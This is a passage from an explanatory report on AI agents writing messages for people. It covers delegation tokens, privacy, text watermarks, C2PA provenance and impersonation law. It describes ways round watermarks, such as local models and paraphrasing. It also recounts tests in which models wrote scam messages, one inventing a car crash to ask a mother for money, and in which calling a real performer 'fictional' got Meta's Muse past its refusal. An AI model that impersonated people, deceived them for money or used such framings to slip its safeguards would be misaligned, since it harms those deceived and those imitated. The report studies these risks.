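Several proposals from 2025 adapt OAuth to AI agents. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) suggests one token for the user, one for the agent and a third that records what the user has delegated to the agent. It also discusses how to turn a permission in everyday language, such as "only answer questions about dates", into rules that software can enforce. *OAuth 2.0 Extension: On-Behalf-Of User Authorization for AI Agents* (Senarath and Dissanayaka, 2025) proposes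 a smaller change. The app would have to identify the agent when requesting access, so that Ana's consent screen showed which agent she was letting in, not just which company's app it ran on. This proposal is an Internet-Draft, a working paper that anyone may submit and that lapses after six months unless renewed.

Agent cards are part of Agent2Agent, a protocol that Google introduced in April 2025 and later handed to the Linux Foundation. Companies can already use the protocol, mainly to connect business software. A card is a file at a fixed web address that lists an agent's name, provider, skills and accepted ways of logging in. Other agents read it before they hand work to that agent. The card describes the agent but doesn't show that the person it claims to represent authorized it.

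The World Wide Web Consortium made decentralised identifiers a standard in 2022. Each identifier leads to a document with public keys, and its holder can prove control of it without relying on one central registry. The social network Bluesky gives one to every account. Ana's assistant could have its own identifier, and she could sign a credential that lets it answer her messages. Such uses for AI agents are still mostly proposals and prototypes. As with any key pair, somebody also has to confirm whose identifier it is.

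AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* reports that the agent signs every request it sends to a website and gives chatgpt.com as its origin. A site that checks the signature can tell that ChatGPT's agent is visiting, but a site that looks only at the browser name may mistake it for ordinary Chrome. The signature doesn't include what the user allowed the agent to do.

None of these proposals helps Ben in an ordinary chat. The Messages plugin sends text through an app built for people, and the message has no field for a token. Telegram seems to come closest. Its developer documentation describes bots that answer for a business account, and a field that identifies the bot that wrote a message. But the field is available only for outgoing messages, so it shows the bot's identity to the account's owner and not to the recipient.

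Email solved part of this problem decades ago. *Standard for the Format of ARPA Internet Text Messages* (Crocker, 1982) has a "From" field for the author and a separate "Sender" field for the agent that sends the message, which may be a "person, system or process". Some mail programs still show "on behalf of" when the two differ. But nothing forces an AI assistant to fill in the "Sender" field, and an assistant that works through a person's own mailbox has no technical need to.

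### The people on the other side of the archive

Even a perfect token records only Ana's permission. Her assistant also reads what Ben wrote to her, and nobody asked him.

The archive that Wellyanto and colleagues used to imitate one man involved 2,949 correspondents. Notifying them all would take about 49 hours at one minute per person, and a few had died. Getting everyone's agreement would be hopeless. Even if each person had a 99 percent chance of agreeing, the chance that all 2,949 would agree is less than one in a trillion.

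Group chats have the same problem on a smaller scale, because one member with the plugin exposes the whole thread, as The Next Web points out. If each of ten members independently has a 10 percent chance of using such an assistant, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent.

Ben may have grounds to object even though he sent the messages to Ana willingly. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy explains why. In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) and her later book *Privacy in Context* (2010), she argues that people share information in a setting, such as a family or a doctor's office, and that each setting has norms about where the information may go next. A flow of information that breaks those norms violates privacy, even if the information was never secret. She describes a flow by its subject, sender, recipient and type of information, and by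 the terms on which the information is passed on.

Suppose Ben wrote to his sister Ana in March that he had lost his job and hadn't told their mother. He told her in confidence. In December, their mother asks Ana's assistant whether Ben can help pay for a holiday. The assistant finds the message in the archive and replies, "I don't think so, he's still looking for work." The reply is accurate and sounds like Ana, but it breaks Ben's confidence, and Ana may not know that the assistant had sent it.

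Stricter norms apply to a lawyer's messages to a client. Holland & Hart warn that a client's use of the plugin could affect whether these messages stay confidential, though the law on this is unsettled. They advise lawyers to discuss this with clients and to leave the approval step for each message switched on.

Under Nissenbaum's theory, a new flow of information that breaks the old norms is suspect at first, but it can be justified if it serves the purposes of the setting better than those norms do. For example, if Ana is nearly blind, Ben would surely want her assistant to read his messages aloud to her.

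There is also a good argument that Ben has no claim. People have always been free to reread their letters, show them to a friend and ask for advice on how to answer. Freedom of the Press Foundation makes a similar point about the plugin. Ben's contacts could already screenshot his messages and store them with any company, so his privacy depends on whether the person he is writing to will respect it. Walsh replies that a person who takes a screenshot breaks a confidence herself, while the plugin lets a third party into the conversation. Dave Richardson of the security company Lookout considers Walsh's comparison with spyware "a little too strong", because the user has to switch the feature on, but he still sees a significant risk.

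The argument from old letters is convincing when Ana searches her messages and reads the results herself, because the software is doing something she could do by hand in an afternoon. Letting Ben veto that search could also do real harm, because someone who had received years of threats would need the sender's consent to search them for evidence.

Comparing the software to a friend who helps Ana write a letter is much less convincing when the software answers other people. The friend knows which parts are confidential, can be embarrassed, and will forget most of it. An assistant can combine a remark Ben made in 2017 with one from last week and send the result to somebody else in seconds. It may have no record of the terms on which Ben made either remark, since people seldom write those down.

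Three remedies are possible, and each suits a different use.

- **Notice** tells Ben that Ana uses an assistant. It costs little if it travels with the messages that the assistant sends. It is a nuisance if every search of an old chat produces an alert, and he would soon ignore those alerts.
- **Opt-out** lets him exclude his messages. He can only use it if he knows about the assistant, so it needs notice first. It also needs software that respects his choice. The Next Web sees no obvious way for Apple to block the plugin without changing how Macs grant access to the message files, which would break legitimate programs as well.
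- **Opt-in** leaves his messages out until he agrees. Proton suggests a mild version, in which users consider asking their contacts for permission. Shi and colleagues worked this way, so it is feasible for research. For everyday use it would remove most of the context that makes an assistant's replies sensible.

The case for requiring even notice is weak for private searches. Notice seems a reasonable minimum for automatic replies, because Ben is deciding how to respond to someone who may not be there. Opt-in is easiest to defend when Ana trains a model on the conversations and gives it to somebody else, because what Ben said in confidence then goes outside the relationship and neither of them can get it back.

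### What a missing token means

All of this helps with assistants whose makers want to identify them, but an impostor leaves the field empty. If a messaging app one day labelled messages from Ana's assistant, Ben could rely on the label when it appeared, but he would learn little from its absence.

A missing delegation token is only limited evidence that a person wrote a message, and how limited depends on how many permitted assistants use tokens. Suppose Ben's contacts send him 1,000 messages, of which permitted assistants write 300, and only 100 of those 300 carry a token. Software then wrote 200 of the 900 messages without a token, or 22 percent, compared with 30 percent of all the messages. If every permitted assistant used a token, a message without one would come either from a person or from someone hiding their use of software. Platforms could then act against unmarked automation more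 easily, because honest users would no longer have a reason to use it. Ben still couldn't tell from a missing token whether a person or hidden software had written to him.

A thief who has taken over Ana's account may not need to leave the field empty, because he can open her settings and approve his own model as her assistant. The service will then issue a token with "ana" as the subject and his model as the actor, and every check will succeed. The service could require a new face scan or a second device before any new grant of permission, which would stop some thieves. Without a step like that, the record of what Ana allowed is only as reliable as the login check on her account.

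## Marking where a message came from

A delegation token can record that Ana let software answer for her, but nothing in an ordinary chat shows Ben which messages the software wrote. A watermark or a signed record could show him. A watermark is a pattern in the choice of words, so it stays with the text when somebody copies it, but it only works in long texts. A signed record is separate data, attached to a text or file, that identifies who or what produced it. It works even for a single word but is easy to lose.

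### How a watermark gets into the text

A language model usually has several acceptable next words and settles the choice at random. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, proposed hiding a signal in these choices. Before each new token, their software does the following:

1. It calculates a hash of the previous token.
2. It uses the hash to split the model's vocabulary at random into a "green" list and a "red" list.
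3. It raises the scores of all green tokens by a fixed amount.
4. It lets the model pick a token from the adjusted probabilities.

Suppose the model is equally likely to follow "Sunday is" with "great" or "perfect", and only "perfect" is green. The boost the researchers used in one test raises the chance of "perfect" from 50 to 88 percent. After a different word, "great" may be the green one, so a reader notices no preference. Where only one word fits, such as "Obama" after "Barack", the boost changes almost nothing.

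A detector doesn't need the model. It repeats the first two steps for every token in a text, counts the green ones and calculates

z = (G − pT) / √(T p (1 − p))

Here G is the number of green tokens, T is the total number of tokens, and p is the expected share of green tokens in a text whose writer doesn't know the lists. The top of the fraction is the surplus of green tokens, and the bottom is the size of a typical chance fluctuation. Kirchenbauer and colleagues count a text as marked if z is above 4, which happens in about 3 of 100,000 unmarked texts.

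If p = 0.5 and three quarters of a text's tokens are green, z is 5 / 2.24, or 2.2, for 15 green tokens out of 20, and 50 / 7.07, or 7.1, for 150 out of 200. The shorter text is weak evidence of a mark, because about one in 48 unmarked texts of that length would have at least 15 green tokens. Ana's request for 400 euros has about ten tokens, so z would be only 3.2 even if all of them were green.

A smaller green list makes each green token stronger evidence, and Kirchenbauer and colleagues write that their method can detect texts as short as 25 tokens. But detection requires the model to have real choices between words, and a reply like "yes, 7 is fine" offers few. Information Age reports that the EU's marking rules exempt "very short text".

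Ben's phone could combine the evidence from several messages. If three quarters of the tokens are green, z reaches 4 at 64 tokens, which is six or seven messages as short as Ana's request. But if Ana typed half of the messages herself, the green share drops to 62.5 percent and z doesn't reach 4 until 256 tokens.

A good personal model may also carry a weaker watermark than a general one. Training on Ana's archive makes her usual phrases much more likely than the alternatives, which leaves fewer word choices that the watermark can influence.

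### What the large providers use

Google has marked the text of its Gemini chatbot since 2024 with a method called SynthID-Text. At each step, the software draws several candidate tokens and gives each a score calculated from a secret key and the preceding tokens. A knockout tournament that favours high scores then selects one candidate. A detector with the same key checks whether a text's average score is higher than chance would produce.

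In August 2026, Anthropic began marking Claude's text with a version of the same method. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* now lists 19 Claude models with text watermarks. The mark may be unreliable for six of the older models if a developer changes the settings that control how randomly the model picks words.

OpenAI followed in October. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that OpenAI planned to mark text from ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in the EU within weeks, while developers who build on its models can choose whether to turn on the watermark. A developer outside the EU could therefore build an assistant on an OpenAI model and leave its text unmarked.

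Measured detection rates are modest even for texts much longer than a chat message. In *Watermarks Without Verification*, Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026) tested the public version of SynthID-Text on two freely downloadable models. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 1 percent of unmarked texts, the detector found 39 percent of marked passages at 200 tokens and 56 to 59 percent at 400. OpenAI reports that its own method detects about 80 percent at 200 tokens, with the same target for false alarms.

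The green-list method did better in its original test, where the detector caught 98.4 percent of 200-token texts at a stricter threshold. The models and texts differed, but the method probably explains part of the gap. The green list changes how likely the model is to use each word. The version of SynthID-Text that Nemecek and colleagues tested keeps the overall probabilities the same and changes only the source of the randomness. This protects the quality of the writing but makes the watermark harder to detect.

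Editing weakens the signal further. OpenAI's detection rate fell to 17 percent after a quarter of the words had changed. A moderate edit can have such a large effect because the lists or scores depend on the preceding tokens, so changing one word also weakens the evidence in the words after it. If a method uses the previous four tokens and someone replaces a quarter of the tokens at random, a token remains reliable evidence only if it and the four before it are unchanged. That is true of 0.75⁵, or about 24 percent, of the tokens. OpenAI's method may use a different number of preceding tokens.

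Outsiders can't easily check whether a model carries a watermark. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) had Claude finish sentences that ended in a long number by choosing one of four fruits. A watermark that depends on the preceding tokens should favour particular fruits after particular numbers.

The first ten versions of this test found no sign of a watermark in Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic said was marked. In a redesigned version, the share of answers giving the fruit the model named most often varied by 57 percentage points depending on the last digit, compared with 7 and 12 points for two Claude models that were unmarked at the time. But Fable refused 44 percent of the requests, and refused more often for some digits than for others, so the result was inconclusive under the rules Desyatirikov had set beforehand. After Anthropic listed the other two models as marked,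 a similar pattern appeared in only one of them. An open model without any watermark also showed a swing of this size in one test. Only Anthropic's own detector could settle whether a watermark caused the pattern in Fable.

### Who can read the mark, and what it shows

Anthropic offers its detector to selected organisations such as regulators, news media and researchers, and OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* says access to its detector starts with researchers, so Ben cannot run either.

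If he could, he would need a separate detector for every provider, because each has its own key and no shared detector exists. Each added detector would also raise the chance of a false alarm. If ten detectors each wrongly flag 1 percent of unmarked texts, the chance that at least one flags a message Ana typed herself is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or nearly 10 percent.

Even if he correctly detected a mark, he would learn little about what Ana wanted. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that the mark doesn't show whether Claude wrote a text or heavily edited it, and that Claude's translations also carry it. If Ana wrote a long letter in Spanish and had Claude translate it, the mark would be just as strong as if a thief had Claude write the whole letter. If Claude only corrected her punctuation, there might be no detectable mark, because nearly all the words would still be hers.

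### Impostors who avoid the mark

Software adds these watermarks as the model generates text. Someone who runs a downloaded model on their own computer controls that software and can skip this step. *How AI Text Watermarks Work and Where Major Providers Stand* (Hamamoto, 2026), a survey of the providers' methods, concludes that there is no practical way to force a watermark onto a model someone else has downloaded.

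Iofinova and colleagues suggest that sites distributing open models could slightly alter the weights of each downloaded copy, so that investigators could trace an unauthorised copy to its source. This might help after a crime if the alteration survived further training, but it would not mark the message Ben receives.

A thief who prefers a watermarked commercial model can have a second, unmarked model rephrase its text. Nemecek and colleagues cite a theoretical result that an attacker who can produce rewrites and judge their quality can remove any watermark that preserves the text's quality. Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri (2026), in *Watermarking*, likewise treat strong watermarking as impossible against an attacker who adapts. Providers can still recognise a lot of text that nobody has tried to disguise, which helps them find careless operators, although most of that text will come from people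 who had nothing to hide.

### What a signed record contains

The main standard for signed records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies. C2PA (2025) defines provenance as the facts about the history of a piece of digital content. Its records, called content credentials, are best known from photos and other images. The data in one record is a manifest, which has three main parts:

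- Assertions are individual statements, for example that a generative model made the image or that somebody cropped it.
- The claim gathers the assertions together and includes a hash of each.
- The signature comes from the software or device that made the claim.

One assertion ties the manifest to the content by including the content's hash. C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, sets out the order of the checks. A program first finds the latest manifest and its claim. It verifies the signature and time stamp, and checks that the signer's credential is still valid. Then it checks the assertions, repeats the process for any earlier material that went into the file, and finally compares the content with the hash.

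If everything matches, the signer made these statements about exactly this content. The statements may still be false, and the signer is often a company. When Claude makes an image, the record shows that somebody used Claude, but not who.

### Content credentials for plain text

A text message has no file to hold a manifest, but the C2PA standard now covers plain text. *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text* (Constable and Hadley, 2026), by two Unicode specialists, describes how this works. Unicode, the system that assigns a number to every character, includes 256 invisible characters called variation selectors, which normally choose between forms of the preceding character. A byte has 256 possible values, so C2PA's scheme writes the manifest as a string of these characters, one for each byte. *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors* lists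 this as one of three methods for text in version 2.4 of the standard. The other two are for web pages and for structured text such as program code.

The invisible characters survive copying and pasting, but a 2,000-byte manifest would add 2,000 of them to Ana's eight words, far more than fit in one ordinary SMS. The record is also tied to the exact wording, so if she changes "Sunday" to "Sun" before sending, the hash no longer matches and her software has to make a new record.

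Constable and Hadley object that the scheme breaks Unicode's rules for variation selectors. Unicode has deprecated or abandoned several earlier attempts to hide information in invisible characters. A messaging app might therefore reasonably delete these characters as junk. According to *c2pa_unstructured_text*, a software library that implements the scheme, the standard recommends it only where no other method is feasible.

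A manifest can also be stored online, separately from the content, which C2PA suggests for formats that cannot hold one. A chat message would then need to carry a reference to its manifest, because thousands of people send "ok see you then" every day and the words alone would not identify the right manifest. Whoever ran the store might also learn when Ben looked up a message.

Whether a photo keeps its provenance metadata in a chat depends largely on how somebody sends it. OpenAI warns that uploading, converting or sharing a file can strip the metadata. Messaging apps often convert photos by compressing them, but sending a photo as a document usually leaves the file unchanged. A screenshot creates a new image without the original metadata. OpenAI also adds a watermark to its images, partly because metadata is so easily lost. Short text messages have no comparable backup.

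### One reply from the model to Ben's screen

On Wednesday at seven, Ana's assistant replies to Ben's question about dinner: "Sunday at 7 works, see you then." Suppose the assistant uses a commercial model with a watermark and sends the reply through the encrypted messaging app on her computer.

| Stage | Facts known there | Facts passed on | Facts lost at the handover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Which model wrote the text, when, and for which customer | The words, with a watermark too short to detect | The provider's own record that its model wrote them |
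| Ana's assistant | That a model wrote the reply, what Ana allowed, and whether she approved or changed this message | The words and a command to send them | Authorship, permission and approval |
| Messaging service | Ana's account, her device and the time | The encrypted message, her account and the time | Nothing about authorship, because none of it arrived |
| Ben's screen | The words, Ana's name and the time | A screenshot, if he forwards one | Any remaining link to her account |

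The largest loss of information happens when the assistant enters the message into the messaging app. The assistant has all the facts Ben would want, but the app only has a place for the message text. A better watermark would not change this, because the model provider adds the watermark and may not know who Ana is or whether she allowed the reply. The label therefore has to come from the assistant.

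A service with a separate interface for bots can identify the message as sent by software, but it would still have to tell Ben.

### What the systems would have to agree on

Suppose Ben's app is to show "written by Ana's assistant, with her permission". This combines three statements: software wrote these words, the software was Ana's assistant, and Ana had allowed it to send such a message. The record behind the label might look like this:

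```
author:     ana-assistant
on behalf:  ana
text hash:  9f2c...
chat:       ana, ben
sent:       Wed 9 Dec 2026, 19:00
grant:      replies about scheduling, until Fri 11 Dec, 18:00
            (signed with Ana's key)
signature:  (made with the assistant's key)
```

For Ben to be able to rely on it, the companies involved would have to agree on at least six things.

1. The message needs a field for its author, separate from the account that sends it. The field should sit inside the encryption, so that the service doesn't learn which of Ana's messages come from software.
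2. The assistant needs its own identifier and key. Ana signs a grant that names them, and Ben's app checks her signature with a public key that he has already confirmed is hers.
3. The assistant's signature has to cover the text, the chat and the time. Otherwise somebody could take the label from the dinner reply and attach it to a request for money.
4. Ben's app needs a way to find out whether Ana has withdrawn the grant.
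5. Everyone has to mean the same thing by "written". If Ana changes "7" to "7:30", the label could still name the assistant as the author, or it could read "drafted by Ana's assistant, edited by Ana".
6. The label has to appear outside the message bubble, in a place where a sender can't type. Otherwise an impostor could simply write the words "with her permission" himself.

The scope is again the weakest part, because Ben's app can't check by calculation whether "Sunday at 7 works" is about scheduling. A label limited to "sent by Ana's assistant" would avoid this problem but give Ben less assurance.

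The cryptography for all this exists, but there is no agreement on how to use it. In *AI Identity*, Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) reviewed about 80 sources on the identity of AI agents and found no standard that covers delegation from beginning to end. The products on the market use incompatible credentials and are built on different definitions of delegation. According to a figure cited in the review, 45.6 percent of organisations run their agents on shared keys. If Ana's assistant and a thousand others used the same key, a signature made with it could not show which of them had written to Ben.

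A label with all six properties would still depend on an honest assistant, since a program that signs as "ana-assistant" could also sign words that Ana typed. Otsuka and colleagues point out that a check on what an agent is does not guarantee what it will do. Ben would know whose assistant wrote to him but would still have to decide whether to believe what it said about the 400 euros.

### How readers may misread a missing mark

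A detected watermark is fairly strong evidence that the marked model wrote a message, but a missing one is only weak evidence that it didn't. At the rates that Nemecek and colleagues measured for 200 tokens, detecting a mark has a likelihood ratio of 39, and not detecting one has a ratio of 61 / 99, or 0.62. If Ben had put the probability that this marked model wrote a long email at 50 percent, finding no mark would lower it only to 38 percent. For a ten-token message, the probability would hardly change. Finding no mark also gives him no information about whether a model that never carries a mark wrote the message.

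Visible labels cause a subtler problem. Suppose Ben gets 1,000 messages. His contacts typed 600, their permitted assistants wrote 390, and thieves' models wrote 10. If every permitted assistant labels its messages, 610 remain unlabelled.

| | Before labels | Among unlabelled messages |
|---|---|---|
| Software wrote the message | 400 of 1,000 (40%) | 10 of 610 (1.6%) |
| A thief sent the message | 10 of 1,000 (1%) | 10 of 610 (1.6%) |

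Ben can now be much more confident that a person typed an unlabelled message. But he should be slightly less confident that it is honest, because only honest messages have been labelled. He may easily draw the opposite conclusion and trust a thief's message more because it has no label.

In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) found an effect of this kind with news headlines. When they put warnings on some false headlines, readers judged the false headlines without warnings to be more accurate. People may react differently to messages from a sister than to headlines from strangers, but the reasoning behind the mistake would be the same.

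Labels can also hurt the people who use them honestly. In *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships* (2023), Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues had pairs of people chat, some with software suggesting replies. Using the suggestions improved how partners saw each other, but the more people suspected a partner of using them, the less cooperative they rated that partner. Ben might find "written by Ana's assistant" cold, even under a kind message that Ana had read and approved. If labels have this effect, Ana has a reason to choose an assistant that doesn't add them.

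Nemecek and colleagues report that OpenAI raised a related concern in 2024, that people who write in a second language would face more suspicion over marked text because they rely more on AI for help with their wording.

### Proof that Ben can show to others

Anyone with the right public keys can check the signatures in the record above. As a side effect, Ben can prove to a stranger what Ana's assistant wrote. Some encrypted messengers deliberately avoid giving recipients this kind of proof.

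In Signal, Ana's and Ben's phones share secret keys. For each message, her phone calculates a short code from the text and one of these keys, and Ben's phone repeats the calculation. If the codes match, somebody with the key wrote the message. Ben knows that he didn't, so it must have come from Ana's phone. But he can't use the code to prove this to anyone else, because his own phone could have calculated the same code for a message he invented. Cryptographers call this deniability.

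Deniability gives Ana some of the protection of a private conversation. If she writes to Ben that she plans to quit her job in January, he can show her boss a screenshot, but he can't prove cryptographically that she wrote it. The protection is limited, since the boss may believe the screenshot anyway.

Whether signatures are transferable may matter more when somebody else uses Ana's device. Iofinova and colleagues describe an acquaintance who wants to harm a person and sends a resignation or a confession to stealing in that person's style. An acquaintance with full access to Ana's devices might also be able to sign the message properly. If the signature were transferable, Ana would have to explain away cryptographic proof of something she never wrote.

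The label does not strictly need transferable proof. Ana's messaging app could put the author field into the part of the message that the shared code protects. Ben's app could then show "sent by Ana's assistant" without giving him proof he could show to anyone else. He would have to rely on Ana's app to fill in the field correctly, because the assistant would not sign the message separately. If Ana later denied that her assistant had asked for the 400 euros, neither a bank nor a court could settle the dispute from the code.

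Watermarks hardly affect deniability as long as all of a provider's customers get the same mark. Anthropic states that its watermark contains nothing about the user. But a provider that gave each customer a different key could trace a text to a customer by testing which key matched. Nemecek and colleagues point out that nobody outside the company could tell whether it was doing this.

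## What companies and the law require

A thief impersonating Ana has no reason to add a label such as "sent by Ana's assistant" to his message to Ben, so others would have to stop him. The company behind the language model could refuse to write the request for 400 euros, a company that hosts imitations of real people could refuse to run one of Ana, and the messaging platform could close the account. If none of them stops him, a court can still punish him, but only if the police find him.

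### What chatbots agreed to write

In early 2025, Iofinova and colleagues asked five models for four messages, without trying to trick them. Two of the messages, an angry resignation to a boss and a confession to a friend about stealing cash from her wallet, could ruin somebody's relationships. The other two could be used in a scam. One asked the user's parents to promote an online art shop, and the other asked a friend to send 200 dollars immediately through an unfamiliar payment site.

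The models wrote 18 of the 20 messages in some form. Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o and two small downloadable models, Llama 3 and Phi 3.5, wrote every message, although GPT-4o prompted for confirmation before writing the resignation. Claude 3.5 Haiku did not write the resignation or the confession. It flagged the loan request as phishing but produced a version requesting a bank transfer instead of a payment through the suspicious site. The researchers count Claude as the only model with meaningful safeguards, but a friend who received its version of the loan request could still lose the money.

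In the Princeton study, Shi and colleagues similarly found that many models refused when asked directly for a deception, but all of them eventually took part in one. If the researchers gave a model that was playing a real person the name of an account on Venmo, a payment app, the model began asking for money without being told to. In one chat, Claude told the person's mother about a car crash, a concussion and more than $2,000 in medical bills, and asked her to help.

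The makers of these models have since replaced them, and the current ones may behave differently. The companies' written rules were already stricter than the models' behavior in the tests. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 forbid fraud, scams and impersonation. They also forbid using someone's likeness without consent in a way that could confuse people about what is authentic. The policies give photorealistic images and voices as examples, so it is unclear whether a person's texting style counts. Anthropic's policy of 2024 barred users from convincing people that they were talking to a human when they weren't. Read literally, that would rule out an assistant that answers Ben as Ana, even with Ana's full agreement.

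### Why a request for money is hard to refuse

"Write to my mother that I need money" is usually an honest request. Students send it, and so do people who have lost their wallet abroad, which is the story in one of the test messages. A chatbot filter that reads only that sentence can't distinguish an honest user from a thief. Iofinova and colleagues accept that telling harmful requests from harmless ones can depend on context, but they still want developers to train their models to refuse more requests.

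The provider may have some context, and can easily recognise a user who writes to forty mothers in forty different names or asks for help with a stolen account. But a few hundred pasted messages from Ana are weak evidence of impersonation, because her own assistant would have them in its prompt too. A careful thief can also have the model write a week of harmless chat in Ana's style and then type the eight words about the money himself, so that no request to the model mentions a loan.

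Refusal is easier to justify if the model is connected to a real account. Wellyanto and colleagues suggest letting an agent act alone only when little is at stake and requiring a person's approval for financial commitments. They add that a separate program has to enforce this, because users can get a model to ignore the instructions in its prompt. Such a rule would have stopped Ana's assistant from asking Ben for money without her approval, but it would not stop a thief, who would approve the message.

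None of this binds someone who runs a downloaded model. Iofinova and colleagues warn that training a model on a person's messages can undo part of its safety training and weaken its refusals, even if the operator only wanted a better imitation. They told the companies about their results, but see no feasible way to repair open models that people have already downloaded.

### When a host plays a real person

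Some companies run chatbots that imitate real people for users who know they are talking to software. These users are not deceived, but the people being imitated may not have agreed to it.

*No One Is Like This* (Cole, 2026) describes a test of Meta's chatbot Muse. Fans had told Vanniall, an adult performer, that they "practiced" talking to her with chatbots. She pretended to be a fan who would soon meet her at a convention and asked Muse to play her. Muse agreed to stay in character until she ended the game.

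She then told Muse that the character shouldn't say no to anything. Muse refused because the request involved a real person. When she suggested that it could research what Vanniall normally consents to, it refused again and gave a good reason: "her work boundaries aren't personal consent to this roleplay." But Muse did create a "fictional" version of Vanniall identical to the real one, and with light prompting it went on to a sexually explicit roleplay in which the character accepted and escalated every advance. The scenario resembled a real incident in which a drunk fan grabbed Vanniall at a convention and let go only when she threatened to call security.

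If the word "fictional" can switch off a safeguard, the safeguard protects a person's name but still allows the person to be impersonated. The test also shows why disclosure is not enough. Muse had told its user at the start that it was playing a role, so requiring chatbots to identify themselves would have changed nothing. The problem was that Vanniall had not given permission. One woman ran the test with help from a few others, so it cannot show how often Muse behaves this way. IBTimes UK's *Meta's New AI Chatbot Reportedly Sexts While Impersonating Real Women* (2026) reports that critics had also objected to a Meta feature that let users generate images of people with public Instagram accounts.

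People who give permission for a digital version of themselves can still lose control of it. In 2023, the influencer Caryn Marjorie let a company called Forever Voices sell chats with a digital version of herself for $1 a minute. The Conversation reports that fans spent $70,000 in the first week. Many became sexually aggressive, and the bot played along and sometimes started such conversations. Marjorie, who had expected the bot to behave much as she would, was horrified by the chat logs. After police arrested the head of Forever Voices for attempted arson, she sold the rights to another company, BanterAI. Its version was meant to be friendlier, but she ended it in early 2024 because she felt she had lost control of it. Forever Voices, meanwhile, had kept its own version running.

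Marjorie could withdraw her permission, but she couldn't get the old host's copy deleted unless the host cooperated or a court ordered it. Anyone who licenses a personal model would be wise to specify in the contract who must delete the model and the chat logs, and by when. Wellyanto and colleagues list other questions without clear answers, such as who owns the money a digital twin earns and who is liable if it defames somebody.

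### Reporting an impostor to a platform

The large platforms all forbid impersonation, but they differ in whose reports they accept. In 2025, Instagram said in its help pages that it would respond only to reports from the impersonated person or a representative, such as a parent, and its form asked for a photo of an identity document. WhatsApp let any recipient report a chat, and the report sent the company the last five messages from the other party. The social network X allowed parody accounts but from April 2025 required them to put a word such as "parody" at the start of the account name and to use a different picture from the real person's.

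Instagram's rule keeps strangers from getting accounts removed out of spite, but it also leaves reporting to the impersonated person, who tends to find out last. Caroline Williams could not have reported her impostor for two months because she had never heard of him. If Ben discovers a copy of Ana's account, he has to reach her, and she has to prove her identity with a document. Meanwhile, the copied account keeps messaging her other friends. A platform could let Ben's report trigger something milder than removal, such as a limit on new messages until Ana responds.

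Reporting the account helps less in a takeover, because the account really is Ana's. She needs the platform to give it back, and the platform first has to make sure she isn't another thief pretending to be Ana. That can take days, as it did in Jamaica.

The European Union's Digital Services Act sets a minimum for such procedures. Any hosting service must let anybody report content they consider illegal, and must decide in a "timely, diligent, non-arbitrary and objective manner", though the law sets no fixed deadline. If a service removes something, it must give the affected user its reasons. Larger platforms must also let users contest the decision free of charge, and must temporarily stop processing reports from people who often file plainly unfounded ones. These rules suit a fake profile or a public chatbot but are a poor fit for private messages, which the additional rules for online platforms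 largely leave out.

### Which laws cover imitation in writing

Lawmakers have mostly reacted to cloned voices and faked videos. The table shows how several laws and proposals apply to a short text in Ana's name, and to a voice message or video that imitates her.

| Rule | Text in Ana's name | Imitation of her voice or face | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud laws | Yes, if the sender is after money | Same | Long in force |
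| California's online impersonation law | Yes, if meant to harm or defraud | Same | In force since 2011 |
| US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) impersonation rule | Only if the sender poses as a business or government body | Same | In force since April 2024 |
| EU AI Act, duty to disclose a chatbot | Perhaps, if an assistant answers Ben by itself | Perhaps, if the system converses with him | Applies from August 2026 |
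| EU AI Act, duty to label deepfakes | No | Yes, outside private use | Applies from August 2026 |
| NO FAKES Act (US) | No | Yes | Bill, blocked in the Senate in September 2026 |
| Denmark's likeness proposal | No | Yes, if somebody makes it public | Draft as of June 2026 |
| EU data-protection law | Yes, outside private use | Same | In force since 2018 |

Neither these laws nor copyright protects a writing style as such. Copyright can protect a long letter Ana wrote, so she might rely on copyright against somebody who published her old emails, but it doesn't protect her habit of leaving out full stops. The laws that help her cover what the impostor did with her name or her data, and most of them are older than language models.

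### Fraud and impersonation laws

A thief who gets 400 euros out of Ben by pretending to be Ana has committed fraud in practically any country, whether he used a model, cloned her voice or typed the messages himself. Fraud law treats Ben as the victim because he lost the money, and it may offer Ana little redress for the use of her name.

Iofinova and colleagues criticise California's recent AI laws for leaving out writing style. One law restricts digital replicas of a person's voice or image. Another, on AI transparency, applies only to tools with more than a million users, so it may not cover a model that somebody has downloaded and changed. But an older California law fits Ana's case quite well. Section 528.5 of the state's penal code makes it a crime to impersonate a real person online, credibly and without consent, to harm, intimidate, threaten or defraud somebody. The impersonated person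 can also sue. An impersonation is credible if another person reasonably believed it, or would have. A prosecutor therefore doesn't have to show that the messages matched Ana's style or that software wrote them.

Germany's civil code has long let people act against somebody who uses their name without permission. This can help against a copied account even before the impostor asks anyone for money.

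The FTC's rule also covers text, but only when the sender poses as a government body or a business, or falsely claims to belong to one. It lets the agency go to court to recover victims' money. The rule could cover an impostor who writes as a radio host and charges a guest a fee to appear on the programme, but it does not cover one who writes as somebody's sister. In February 2024, the FTC proposed extending the rule to the impersonation of individuals. The proposal was not yet final in early 2025, when Iofinova and colleagues pointed out that the rule did not mention friends or relatives of the target.

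All these laws are limited in practice because they apply after the event and to people who can be found. Police willing to investigate a loss of 400 euros may be unable to reach an operator who uses a stolen account, an open model and a bank account in someone else's name.

### The EU's disclosure duties

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act imposes several duties concerning transparency, not fraud. Under the article's original text, they apply from 2 August 2026.

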